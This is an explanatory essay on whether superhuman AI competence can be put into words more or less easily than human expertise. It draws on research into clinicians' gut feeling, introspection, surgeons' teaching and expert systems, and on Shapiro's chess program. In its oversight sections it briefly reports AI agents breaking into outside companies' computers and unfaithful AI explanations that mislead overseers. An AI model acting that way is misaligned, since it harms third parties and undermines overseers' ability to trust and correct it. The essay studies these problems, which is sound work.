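# Whether superhuman AI competence is more or less articulable than human expertise

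## What does it mean to put a competence into words?

Competence is reliable success at a task, whether or not the performer can say how it is done. A competence is *articulable* if someone can put it into words, symbols or worked examples that another person can use. Much human skill seems not to be articulable. People ride bicycles and recognise faces without being able to explain how, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi made such *tacit knowledge* famous in the 1960s. AI systems now outperform the best people at chess and a growing number of other tasks. People who want to rely on these systems, learn from them or check them have reason to ask how the systems succeed. Researchers disagree about whether that is easier or harder to find out than how a human expert succeeds.

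A family doctor who sees many feverish children sometimes feels that one of them is seriously ill before being able to say why. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues had doctors in Flanders record, at the end of each consultation and before any test results came back, both a clinical impression based on the child's history and examination and any gut feeling that something was wrong "even if the clinician was unsure why". Their clinical impression was that 3,369 children were not seriously ill, but six of those children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six, and also about 44 children who turned out to be fine. A gut feeling therefore raised the estimated odds of serious infection roughly 25-fold, although with only six cases the true figure could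 be anywhere from 8 to 82.

The researchers then tried to put into words what the doctors could not. They found that a gut feeling went with convulsions, drowsiness, odd breathing, weight loss and, very strongly, parents who thought this illness was unlike any the child had had before. But their statistical models accounted for only about a third of the variation, so they had put some of the skill into words, but not most of it.

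People can describe a competence they lack, so whether clinicians' gut feeling is a skill is a separate question, and the later evidence for it is weaker. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a study of 8,394 English children with coughs and chest infections, found that gut feeling did not predict which children would come back sicker once the analysis took other signs into account. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, set in hospital emergency care, found clinicians' gut feeling of limited use, particularly when it came from trainees.

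### What an explanation can be of

A parent who asks the doctor "why do you think she's ill?" could be asking for different things. The doctor might reply that the child is drowsy and breathing fast, and that these signs often go with serious infection. That reply is a *justification*, which explains why the answer is right, however the doctor reached it. Perhaps the mother's voice first alarmed the doctor, who noticed the breathing only afterwards. An *account of the process* would then mention the mother's voice, because it explains what in the person or system actually produced the answer. A *complete description* would specify what the doctor would conclude about every possible child. People sometimes ask for this from machines, though nobody expects it of a doctor.

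An AI recommendation can do well as one of these and badly as another. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Going straight on would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model recommended going straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This is a respectable justification. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill the women. Under the principle, the vehicle should still go straight on, but the model now recommended swerving into the men. The principle therefore apparently did not determine its recommendation. One pair of answers is weak evidence, since language models' answers vary by chance and the researchers took a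 single answer to each question, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Conversely, an explanation can fully describe a behavior without justifying it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that says "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If true, this completely describes when the model refuses, which is very useful to anyone monitoring it. But it doesn't show that the refusals are right, and they often would be wrong.

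Predicting every output also does not explain how the process works. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, in effect a slide rule, can reproduce the results of human multiplication, though most people do not multiply that way.

### Fidelity and intelligibility

The *fidelity* of an explanation, usually called faithfulness in the AI literature, is how closely it matches what it explains. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

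Nobody can lay an explanation alongside the "true reasoning" and compare the two, so researchers usually test fidelity by prediction. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a listener will expect it to say that penguins can fly. The listener can then ask. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used this example to introduce the test, and Mayne and colleagues have since refined it. They show a model a patient's details and collect its diagnosis and its explanation. Then they pick a second patient from the same records who differs in one or two respects, such as age. Another model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will conclude about the second patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Finally they put the second patient to the first model and count how often the predictor was right. Their score is

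$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. It has gained 9 points out of a possible 30, for a score of 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations mislead.

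Across 18 models and seven sets of yes-or-no questions, Mayne and colleagues found scores between 0.11 and 0.37. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Explanations may not help much beyond simple questions like these. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where the models' ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

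*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) points out that leaving out detail makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true. A doctor who mentions only the mother's voice may leave out a great deal without misleading anyone.

*Intelligibility* is how far a given person can follow and use an explanation. It depends on the person, since a page of blood results may be intelligible to a specialist but useless to a parent. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) suggests testing it directly by having people do the task with and without the explanation, to see whether it makes them better or faster. When the task is predicting a model's behavior, the test is much like the one for fidelity, except that people make the predictions, as in Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

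An explanation can easily be understandable or faithful to the model without being both. Asked in 2023 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. That explanation is easy to follow and its background facts are correct, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people thought an explanation was and how well it predicted the model's other answers. They also note that the raw numbers that make up a model are by definition a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but people can do almost nothing with them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) calls this a double bind, in which work on either quality alone tends to produce explanations that fail on the other.

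### What there is to explain inside a language model

The raw numbers are called *weights*, or parameters. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical operations on numbers that stand for words, and the weights set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), developers start with random weights and have the model guess the next word in a passage of text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. A modern system has hundreds of billions of weights, enough to cover entire cities if printed out, according to TechSpot. Whatever the model has learned about birds or pork is in those weights, and no one enters a rule about either.

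This is why, in one sense, an AI system comes with a complete description, unlike a doctor. The weights and the program that runs them determine what the system will do with any input, apart from chance in its output.

*Activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. They change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one question to the next. Researchers can record all the activations, alter some to see how the answer changes, or copy them from one prompt into the model's processing of another. Trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings in this way is called *interpretability*. Quanta Magazine compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but says the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

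A *chain of thought* is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did better at simple logic and arithmetic when prompted to write out steps, and since 2024 developers have trained models to do so unprompted (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). A chain of thought differs from a *self-report*, in which a person or model says afterwards how it reached an answer. The model reads its chain of thought as it writes, so the text can be part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) compares the text's role to that of activations, because training shapes it mainly through its contribution to a successful final answer.

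For the same reason, a model may not use the words in its chain of thought the way a reader understands them. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, describes the text in today's models as "usually, but not always, human-legible". A chain of thought may therefore be an account of the process, but someone still has to test whether it is faithful.

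### Two opposing arguments

The argument that AI competence is less articulable than human expertise starts from the model's billions of weights, which work jointly and which training does not require to match concepts that people have words for. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction. Suppose that human-readable rules completely described a large language model. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems turned out much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that whatever language models can do beyond expert systems is exactly what rules cannot capture. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*,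 argue mathematically for a related limit on how short a complete description can be. Cheng's proof is weak at one step, because history shows only that the rule sets people managed to write were weaker, not that every readable rule set must be. Still, a system that outperforms every expert might well rely on patterns that no expert has noticed or named.

The argument that AI competence is more articulable starts from the access investigators have to a model. The Flemish doctor cannot meet the same child twice, once with a frightened mother and once with a calm one, but an investigator can give a model the same case a thousand times and change one detail each time. The model will not get tired or, if each run starts afresh, remember the last version. An investigator can also record every neuron in an artificial network for any number of inputs, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain,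 as the interpretability researcher Chris Olah notes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Language models are also fluent. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports using them to infer experts' unstated methods from examples of their decisions and to write those methods out as steps for novices. Language models might be able to do the same for one another. The argument is weakest where it moves from access to understanding. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its work, which makes it hard to say what the first part had been doing.

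These arguments are partly about different things. Cheng's argument is about complete descriptions, and he accepts that interpretability research can give local and approximate explanations. The argument from access is that people can get accounts of the process in individual cases, which does not require a complete description. Both could be correct. The remaining disagreement is over whether these partial accounts will cover the parts of a system's behaviour that people most need to know about.

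### Why an overseer needs to know

Anyone who hands a decision to someone more capable faces this problem. The *delegate* is the person or AI system that receives the decision, the *overseer* is the person or body that must judge the delegate's decisions, and the *capability gap* is the extent to which the delegate exceeds the overseer at the task. Sometimes the overseer can manage without any explanation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed by Quanta Magazine, gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on, but its predictions seem to work. With many other decisions, the result arrives years later, the harm is irreversible, or nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. An explanation may then be much of the evidence the overseer has.

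How an overseer should treat an AI system depends on which argument is right. If AI competence is more articulable than human expertise, a hospital can reasonably demand fuller explanations from a diagnostic system than from a doctor, and can test those explanations on altered cases before trusting the system with patients. If it is less articulable, the same demand will tend to produce explanations that sound plausible but may not reflect how the system reached its diagnosis, so the hospital would do better to rely on track records and independent checks, and to withhold from the system any decisions that neither can cover.

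Overseers are already relying on the more hopeful answer. The AI Security Institute judged in May 2026 that existing methods of oversight, including reading chains of thought and probing activations, largely work on today's systems but depend on features that may not last. After a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' computers, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinize, because accountability depends on scrutiny.

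Doctors have had longer than overseers of AI to get used to competence that can't be put into words. Van den Bruel and colleagues advise doctors who have an unexplained gut feeling about a child to examine the child fully, tell the parents what to watch for, and seek advice from a more experienced colleague. Someone overseeing an AI system that outperforms every human expert can't take that last step, because no colleague is more expert than the system.

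## How well can human experts explain their own judgements?

The Flemish doctors could not say what alarmed them about a child, but researchers with enough records identified part of it. An expert's failure to explain a skill therefore does not show that the skill cannot be put into words. The expert may be the wrong person to ask, or nobody may have asked in the right way.

Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" applies to all of these cases. A column in Communications of the ACM uses it to explain why early AI did badly at perception. Because people cannot explain how they recognise a face, they could not tell programmers how to make a computer do it.

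The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from writing it down. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it or don't realise that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but a rider can't work through them fast enough to stay upright, so they are more useful to someone building a robot. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. An example is the sense of what other road users will tolerate, which differs from city to city. Collins thinks that people learn this only by living among others who have it, and that nobody knows how to write it down. A doctor's gut feeling might include all three kinds.

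### Reasons people give and causes they miss

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered the best-known evidence that people misreport why they do things. In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it mattered.

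Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some had also watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. Everyone in this group said that the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

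Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people have even a poor inside view of their own judgements by comparing their explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job application in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated the applicant and said how far each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would influence a rating. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the details' real effects, and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgements by applying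 common theories about what causes what, and are right when the theory happens to be right.

These correlations are rough because they are based on only five details. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will even explain choices they never made. They asked participants which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons. This *choice blindness* shows that a sincere, fluent explanation is weak evidence of why someone made a choice, because people can produce one for a choice they didn't make.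 It does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false.

### When reports are accurate

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that experiments like these ask people for information they never had. In their model, people can report whatever they were paying attention to at the time, and they do so directly when they think aloud while working. When they have to explain a whole session afterwards, they have forgotten much of it and may never have paid attention to the cause the experimenter asks about, so they have to infer an answer much as an outsider would.

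The model also suggests which reports to trust. A woman who merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing. But if she immediately names particular goals that fit both the problem and the rest of her behaviour, it is hard to see how she could do so without remembering them.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the stockings study, arguing that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Nisbett and Wilson themselves wondered whether shoppers were "shopping around", holding off on the early pairs in favour of later ones. A shopper who did this could truthfully say that she looked along the row and settled on the last pair, and deny that she preferred stockings on the right. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help an overseer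 much, because someone who wants to know whether a recruiter marks down older applicants is asking about a cause, whatever the recruiter experienced.

Newell and Shanks challenged the belief that unconscious influences often bias people's decisions in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They reviewed three bodies of research, including work on judgements that combine several cues. According to Uhlmann's summary in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, they argue that more reliable and valid measures of awareness reveal more awareness. A person who gives a useless answer to an experimenter's one vague question may still know what influenced their decision.

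### What experts leave out

In Ericsson and Simon's model, parts of a task become automatic with repetition and no longer pass through attention. Practice should therefore make experts better at the task but worse at reporting how they do it.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, known as outstanding teachers, while they taught a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then compared the recordings with a checklist of essential steps and decisions, such as judging how hard it is safe to push. The three surgeons mentioned 43%, 38% and 25% of the decisions. The surgeons mentioned 46 to 61% of the physical steps, but explained how to carry out only 26 to 50% of them.

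Yet the surgeons knew much of what they had left out. The checklist came from interviews in which a researcher went through the films with the same three surgeons and asked about each decision, a method called *cognitive task analysis*. In Collins's terms, much of the missing knowledge was relational. The true gap could be larger, because the checklist omits anything that none of the surgeons mentioned in these interviews. It could also be smaller, because one researcher conducted every interview and there was no accepted list of steps to compare the checklist with.

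*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared the teaching of a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, with a list of steps drawn from three other surgeons. The teachers left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, they described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% under skilled questioning. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found that surgeons describing an emergency artery repair unaided missed nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

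Each of these studies involved between three and eleven surgeons, which is weak support for the figure of about 70% now cited in medical education. The evidence that the recovered steps are useful is better. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which training based on such interviews had an effect of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained this way would score higher than about four in five people trained in the usual way.

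Experts also make false statements about their methods. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is* (Feldon, 2010), psychology researchers with varying amounts of experience designed simulated experiments, analysed the data and explained how they were solving the problems. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, especially where their thinking was more abstract.

### Do experts know what they rely on?

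A stockbroker might say that she goes mainly on earnings growth. To check, researchers can have her judge many companies that vary on the same few cues, and then fit an equation to her judgements:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Each $x$ is a cue, such as earnings growth, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted judgement. The researchers choose the weights $b_1$ to $b_k$ that bring the predictions closest to her actual judgements, then compare these weights with the ones she says she uses.

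This simple equation can miss part of what experts do. Slovic (1969), in *Analyzing the expert judge*, used a related technique to study two stockbrokers who rated shares on 11 factors, and found that for both brokers the importance of one factor often depended on another.

In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies comparing the weights people said they gave to different pieces of information with the weights they actually gave. Most of the participants were stockbrokers or clinical psychologists making diagnoses from personality tests. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson, reading the same studies, were more struck that almost all of them had found at least some agreement. They attributed this agreement to training. Clinicians learn which test scores should point to which diagnosis, so they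 can state roughly the right weights by remembering the rules, without observing their own thinking. On this view, experts' explanations should be most accurate where a profession has clear rules about what ought to count and regularly checks that its members follow them.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that early studies underrated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs all the cues. They had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers' models allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, and found that only 40% of people had weighed everything. Stated and actual weights correlated at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and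 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid more for accuracy, reached only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore seem to have known something about their own choices that observers could not infer, contrary to what Nisbett and Bellows had found. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32.

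About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only slightly. A more serious limit here is that participants were choosing what they liked, which required no expertise, and the researchers supplied the list of attributes. A doctor with a gut feeling has no such list, and the hard part may be noticing that the mother's voice was a cue at all.

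### Building expert systems by interview

Engineers who built expert systems needed specialists to give them rules a computer could run, not just a list of important factors. After the first interviews, an engineer would try the program on real cases and go back to the specialist whenever it gave a bad answer. This sometimes worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, had several hundred rules, and in a 1979 evaluation outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's own doctors.

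But the interviews were slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, called acquiring knowledge its bottleneck. The process is still slow in surgical education, where Sullivan and colleagues estimate that it takes 30 to 35 hours of work to capture each hour of expertise. A program also needs every exception spelled out, whereas a junior doctor can use common sense to fill some of the gaps in an incomplete rule.

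Cheng argues from the weakness of expert systems, but some of that weakness came from the interviews. If surgeons volunteer 44% of the steps in a procedure, a program built from what they volunteer will be poor, even if a complete set of rules exists. Engineers eventually got around the bottleneck by collecting experts' decisions and having a machine work out the rules.

### Is AI held to a double standard?

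If human experts explain themselves this badly, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued this in 2019 in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They say that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, that AI does little worse and in some respects better, and that some proposed regulations could demand more transparency than is necessary or helpful. People justify their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and they prefer this kind of explanation from AI to a description of a system's "architectural innards". In effect, they ask for a justification of the decision without requiring an account of how the system reached it.

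Their claim about people is fair for surgeons' unprompted descriptions, but looks too pessimistic for choices between a few listed options, where Morris and colleagues found good self-knowledge. Guenther and Kasirzadeh (2021) dispute the claim's implications, arguing in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations do require more transparency from algorithms than from people, with consequences for automated transport. One reason to think so is that a hidden fault in driving software can affect every car that runs it, while a driver's hidden bad habit affects one car.

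Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people, but objects that what remains hidden differs. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable, uniform and safe, while AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals. An opaque human recruiter will probably be biased in familiar ways, whereas an opaque AI system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill also mentions the fear that an AI system might pursue its instructions to a catastrophic end that no human would choose. In that case, a plausible explanation could disguise the danger.

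According to Hill, an inability to explain a judgement is more tolerable in a person than in a machine because we have long experience of people. That is a good reason to want more evidence about AI systems, though the evidence need not be an explanation. Hill accepts that the case for holding AI to a higher standard might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and it had proved as predictable over a long period.

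### Do reasons bind the people who give them?

Some philosophers of mind see another difference, which is that people's explanations can influence their later decisions. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, as well as revising their view of her motives. Because people learn to expect such criticism, giving a reason commits them to acting on it, and a reason that played no part in the first decision may guide the next. A separate program that explains an AI system's decisions has no such influence over the system.

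Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments lend this some support. When researchers showed participants the same faces again, those who had missed the switch tended to pick the face they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. Strandberg and colleagues made it look as though people had endorsed the opposite of their real political opinions. Many didn't notice and argued for the new position, and their opinions were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

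Professional judgement is a harder test. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists regularly have to justify themselves, yet the weights they stated still differed substantially from the weights they used. Defenders of the commitment view note that people seldom accuse one another of acting against their stated reasons, which suggests that most people follow them. But inconsistency is often hard to see. For example, nobody watches a recruiter judge the same application twice with only the applicant's age changed. Nisbett and Wilson's condition probably applies here too, in that people follow their stated reasons most closely when someone keeps checking, as when lawyers quote a judge's earlier rulings back in court.

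Even where commitment works, it makes later decisions more predictable without revealing what caused the original one. If the recruiter rejected the first applicant because of his age but cited experience, and has since made experience her rule, her explanation will pass a test based on her future decisions even though it misstates why she rejected him.

The contrast with machines also depends on the kind of machine. The philosophers had in mind an explanation program separate from the system it explains. When a language model explains one decision and then makes another in the same conversation, it processes its explanation along with the new case, so the explanation can affect the next decision. An overseer can test whether it does so reliably by changing the applicant's age and running the case again.

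## Has a machine explained a skill better than the experts who taught it?

In the early 1980s Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student in Donald Michie's AI group at Edinburgh, had a machine work out rules for one small part of chess from examples that experts supplied. The resulting program gave a reason for every verdict, which chess masters could not do. Michie called this *superarticulacy* in a 1986 paper. He claimed that a machine taught by experts could explain their skill more fully than they could.

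### A pawn one step from promotion

White has a king and a pawn, and Black has a king and a rook. It is White's turn, and the pawn is on a7, one step from the end of the board, where it can become a queen. Black's main hope is to stop or delay the promotion, or to capture the new queen immediately. White can force a win in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions of this kind, or 62%.

Michie writes in *Discovery as Collaboration* that grandmasters judge these positions with nearly 100% accuracy but are "very far indeed" from being able to justify every verdict fully. He gives no scores for their explanations. Shapiro (1983) reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that none of the chess books he consulted mentioned the ending. Perhaps masters saw no point in writing about positions they could already judge by eye. If so, some of the missing knowledge was only what Collins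 calls relational.

### Structured induction

Shapiro started from ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that turns examples into a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer leads to a verdict or to another question. His illustration is deciding whether to use an umbrella. The user lists the features that might matter (the weather, whether you are sheltered, whether you are already soaked) and gives some examples with the right decision for each. ID3 then produces this tree:

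- What is the weather?
  - Dry: don't use it.
  - Blustery: don't use it.
  - Wet: are you sheltered?
    - Yes: don't use it.
    - No: are you already soaked?
      - Yes: don't use it.
      - No: use it.

Anyone can follow this. But when Shapiro gave ID3 all 36 features of the chess ending at once, it produced trees with nearly a hundred nodes that were always right and that people could not understand. *Structured induction* avoids this by having people supply an outline first:

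1. The expert names the few questions that matter most to the verdict. If a programmer can't code one of them directly, the expert breaks it into simpler questions, and so on until the programmer can code them all.
2. Starting with the lowest-level questions, the expert supplies example positions with the right answers, and ID3 builds a small tree for each question.
3. The expert reads each tree and looks for positions it gets wrong, which become new examples. Sometimes two positions have the same features but different right answers. Then either the expert has made a mistake or a feature is missing or badly defined.
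4. Each finished tree gets a name and serves as a single question in the tree above it.

Shapiro allowed no tree more than seven questions. His finished program had nine trees on four levels. The top tree asks five questions in order and stops at the first yes:

| Question | Verdict if yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Does Black have a good way to delay the promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
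| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black threaten a delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| (No to all five) | Won | 108,434 |

A skewer is an attack on a king that must then move and expose the piece behind it. The second question is itself a tree of five questions, including whether Black gains time because the white king is in check.

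Shapiro and two students in Illinois, none of them a strong player, built the first version in about four weeks. It misjudged 1,918 positions, just under 1%. The chess master Danny Kopec then supplied batches of positions chosen to make it fail, and the corrections reduced the errors to 227, then 69, then 15.

The program could also print each question it had evaluated, with the answer. Suppose the white king is on g8, the black king on c7 and the rook on d4. The printed verdict is "not won", and the reasons listed are that Black has a good delay based on a double attack and that the black king controls the square where the rook will land. This means that if White's pawn becomes a queen on a8, the rook moves to d8 and attacks the queen and the white king together. The black king protects the rook, so White can do no better than trade the queen for the rook, and the game is drawn.

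This printout describes the process exactly, because it lists the questions that the program ran, but it can still be a poor justification. Shapiro found two positions in which White was already in checkmate, but the program attributed its verdict of "not won" to delays in promoting the pawn. The verdict was correct, but any player would have said that White had lost. ID3 had left out the question about checkmate because other questions happened to cover those positions.

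The evidence that people could follow the explanations is thin, and it comes from two men who had helped to build the program. Kopec thought that a shortened version would be fully adequate for expert users. Shapiro knew nothing about the ending at the start but found that he could eventually discuss it with Kopec as an equal.

### Endgame tables and the human window

An *endgame table* lists every position in an ending with its result or its best move. A computer makes one by working backwards from finished positions. Once Shapiro had a table for his own ending, he used it to find the last 15 errors, and the printouts helped him correct them in under two hours.

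Chess endgame tables can beat masters without helping them understand why. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day tried to win with king and queen against king and rook. The defending moves came from a table built by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. The side with the queen can almost always force a win, but both men failed repeatedly. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson couldn't explain them and neither could his program, because the table's entries, about four million of them, contained only moves.

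The opposite of a table is a program that contains only the rules of chess and calculates every line of play to the end. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, explains that such a program needs very little memory and anyone can understand its method, but nobody could do the calculations in their head. A person could look up moves in a printed copy of the table, but would have no idea why they were good. Programs between these extremes use some memory and some calculation. Michie's *human window* is the part of this range where a person can both understand the method and carry it out.

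He thought programs in important jobs should be inside the window so that people could supervise them. At the Hoogovens steelworks in the 1970s, operators overseeing a computer-controlled rolling mill could not make sense of its behaviour. They learned to stand back, and then failed to step in when they were needed.

An accurate program is not necessarily one that people can understand. Shapiro's unstructured trees judged every position correctly and took about 15% less computation to run than the readable version, so anyone choosing on accuracy and computation alone would have picked the trees that people could not follow.

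### Do machine-made rules help people?

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a stricter standard that Michie proposed in 1988. A *weak* machine learner improves its predictions by learning from data. A *strong* one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An *ultra-strong* one communicates it to people in a form they can use. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated ultra-strong learning experimentally in 2018. A program learned a logical rule from a set of examples, and people shown the rule classified new cases better than people could from the examples alone.

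Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then tested whether such rules could also do harm. They defined the effect of an explanation as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{unaided}}$$

where each $C$ is a group's average accuracy on new questions after training. A negative $E$ means that the explanation made people worse.

Participants played a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with islands and resources in place of rows and columns. They chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in 15 more. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from rules a program had learned. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people, recruited online, who had scored neither very well nor very badly at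 the start.

The explanations helped in positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028), where the rule was simply to create two threats at once and leave the opponent with none. In positions that took three moves, people who saw explanations did worse than those who had worked things out for themselves (p = 0.005). The rule for those positions had seven parts, and nobody could describe it well afterwards. The explanations made no difference for one-move wins, since applying the rule took as much effort as spotting the win. Ai and colleagues conclude that a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and saves work when people use it.

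These results are fragile. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and a separate trial with students left only nine people to analyse, two of them in the group without explanations. But the harmful rule was correct and came from the program's actual strategy, so the most likely explanation is that people learned only part of it. An overseer who demands complete explanations could make worse decisions than one who gets none.

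Researchers have since tried using language models to write the explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who taught themselves with people who read either machine-written explanations or short ones by experts. The task was to learn a strategy for choosing what to find out next. The machine-written explanations were not yet good enough to teach it.

### How much did people contribute?

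Shapiro tried to measure how much his program depended on an outline that people had written. ID3 could rebuild the finished program from 61 examples if it also had the outline. Without the outline, the same examples produced trees that were right about 72% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing "won".

He put this in terms of information. Someone who knows only that White wins 62% of the positions has 0.959 bits of uncertainty about each verdict, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The trees made without the outline removed 0.151 bits on average, while the full program removed all of it. The share due to the outline was therefore

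$$\frac{0.959 - 0.151}{0.959} \approx 0.84$$

or 84%. This may be too high, because ID3 also copes better with a few features at a time than with 36.

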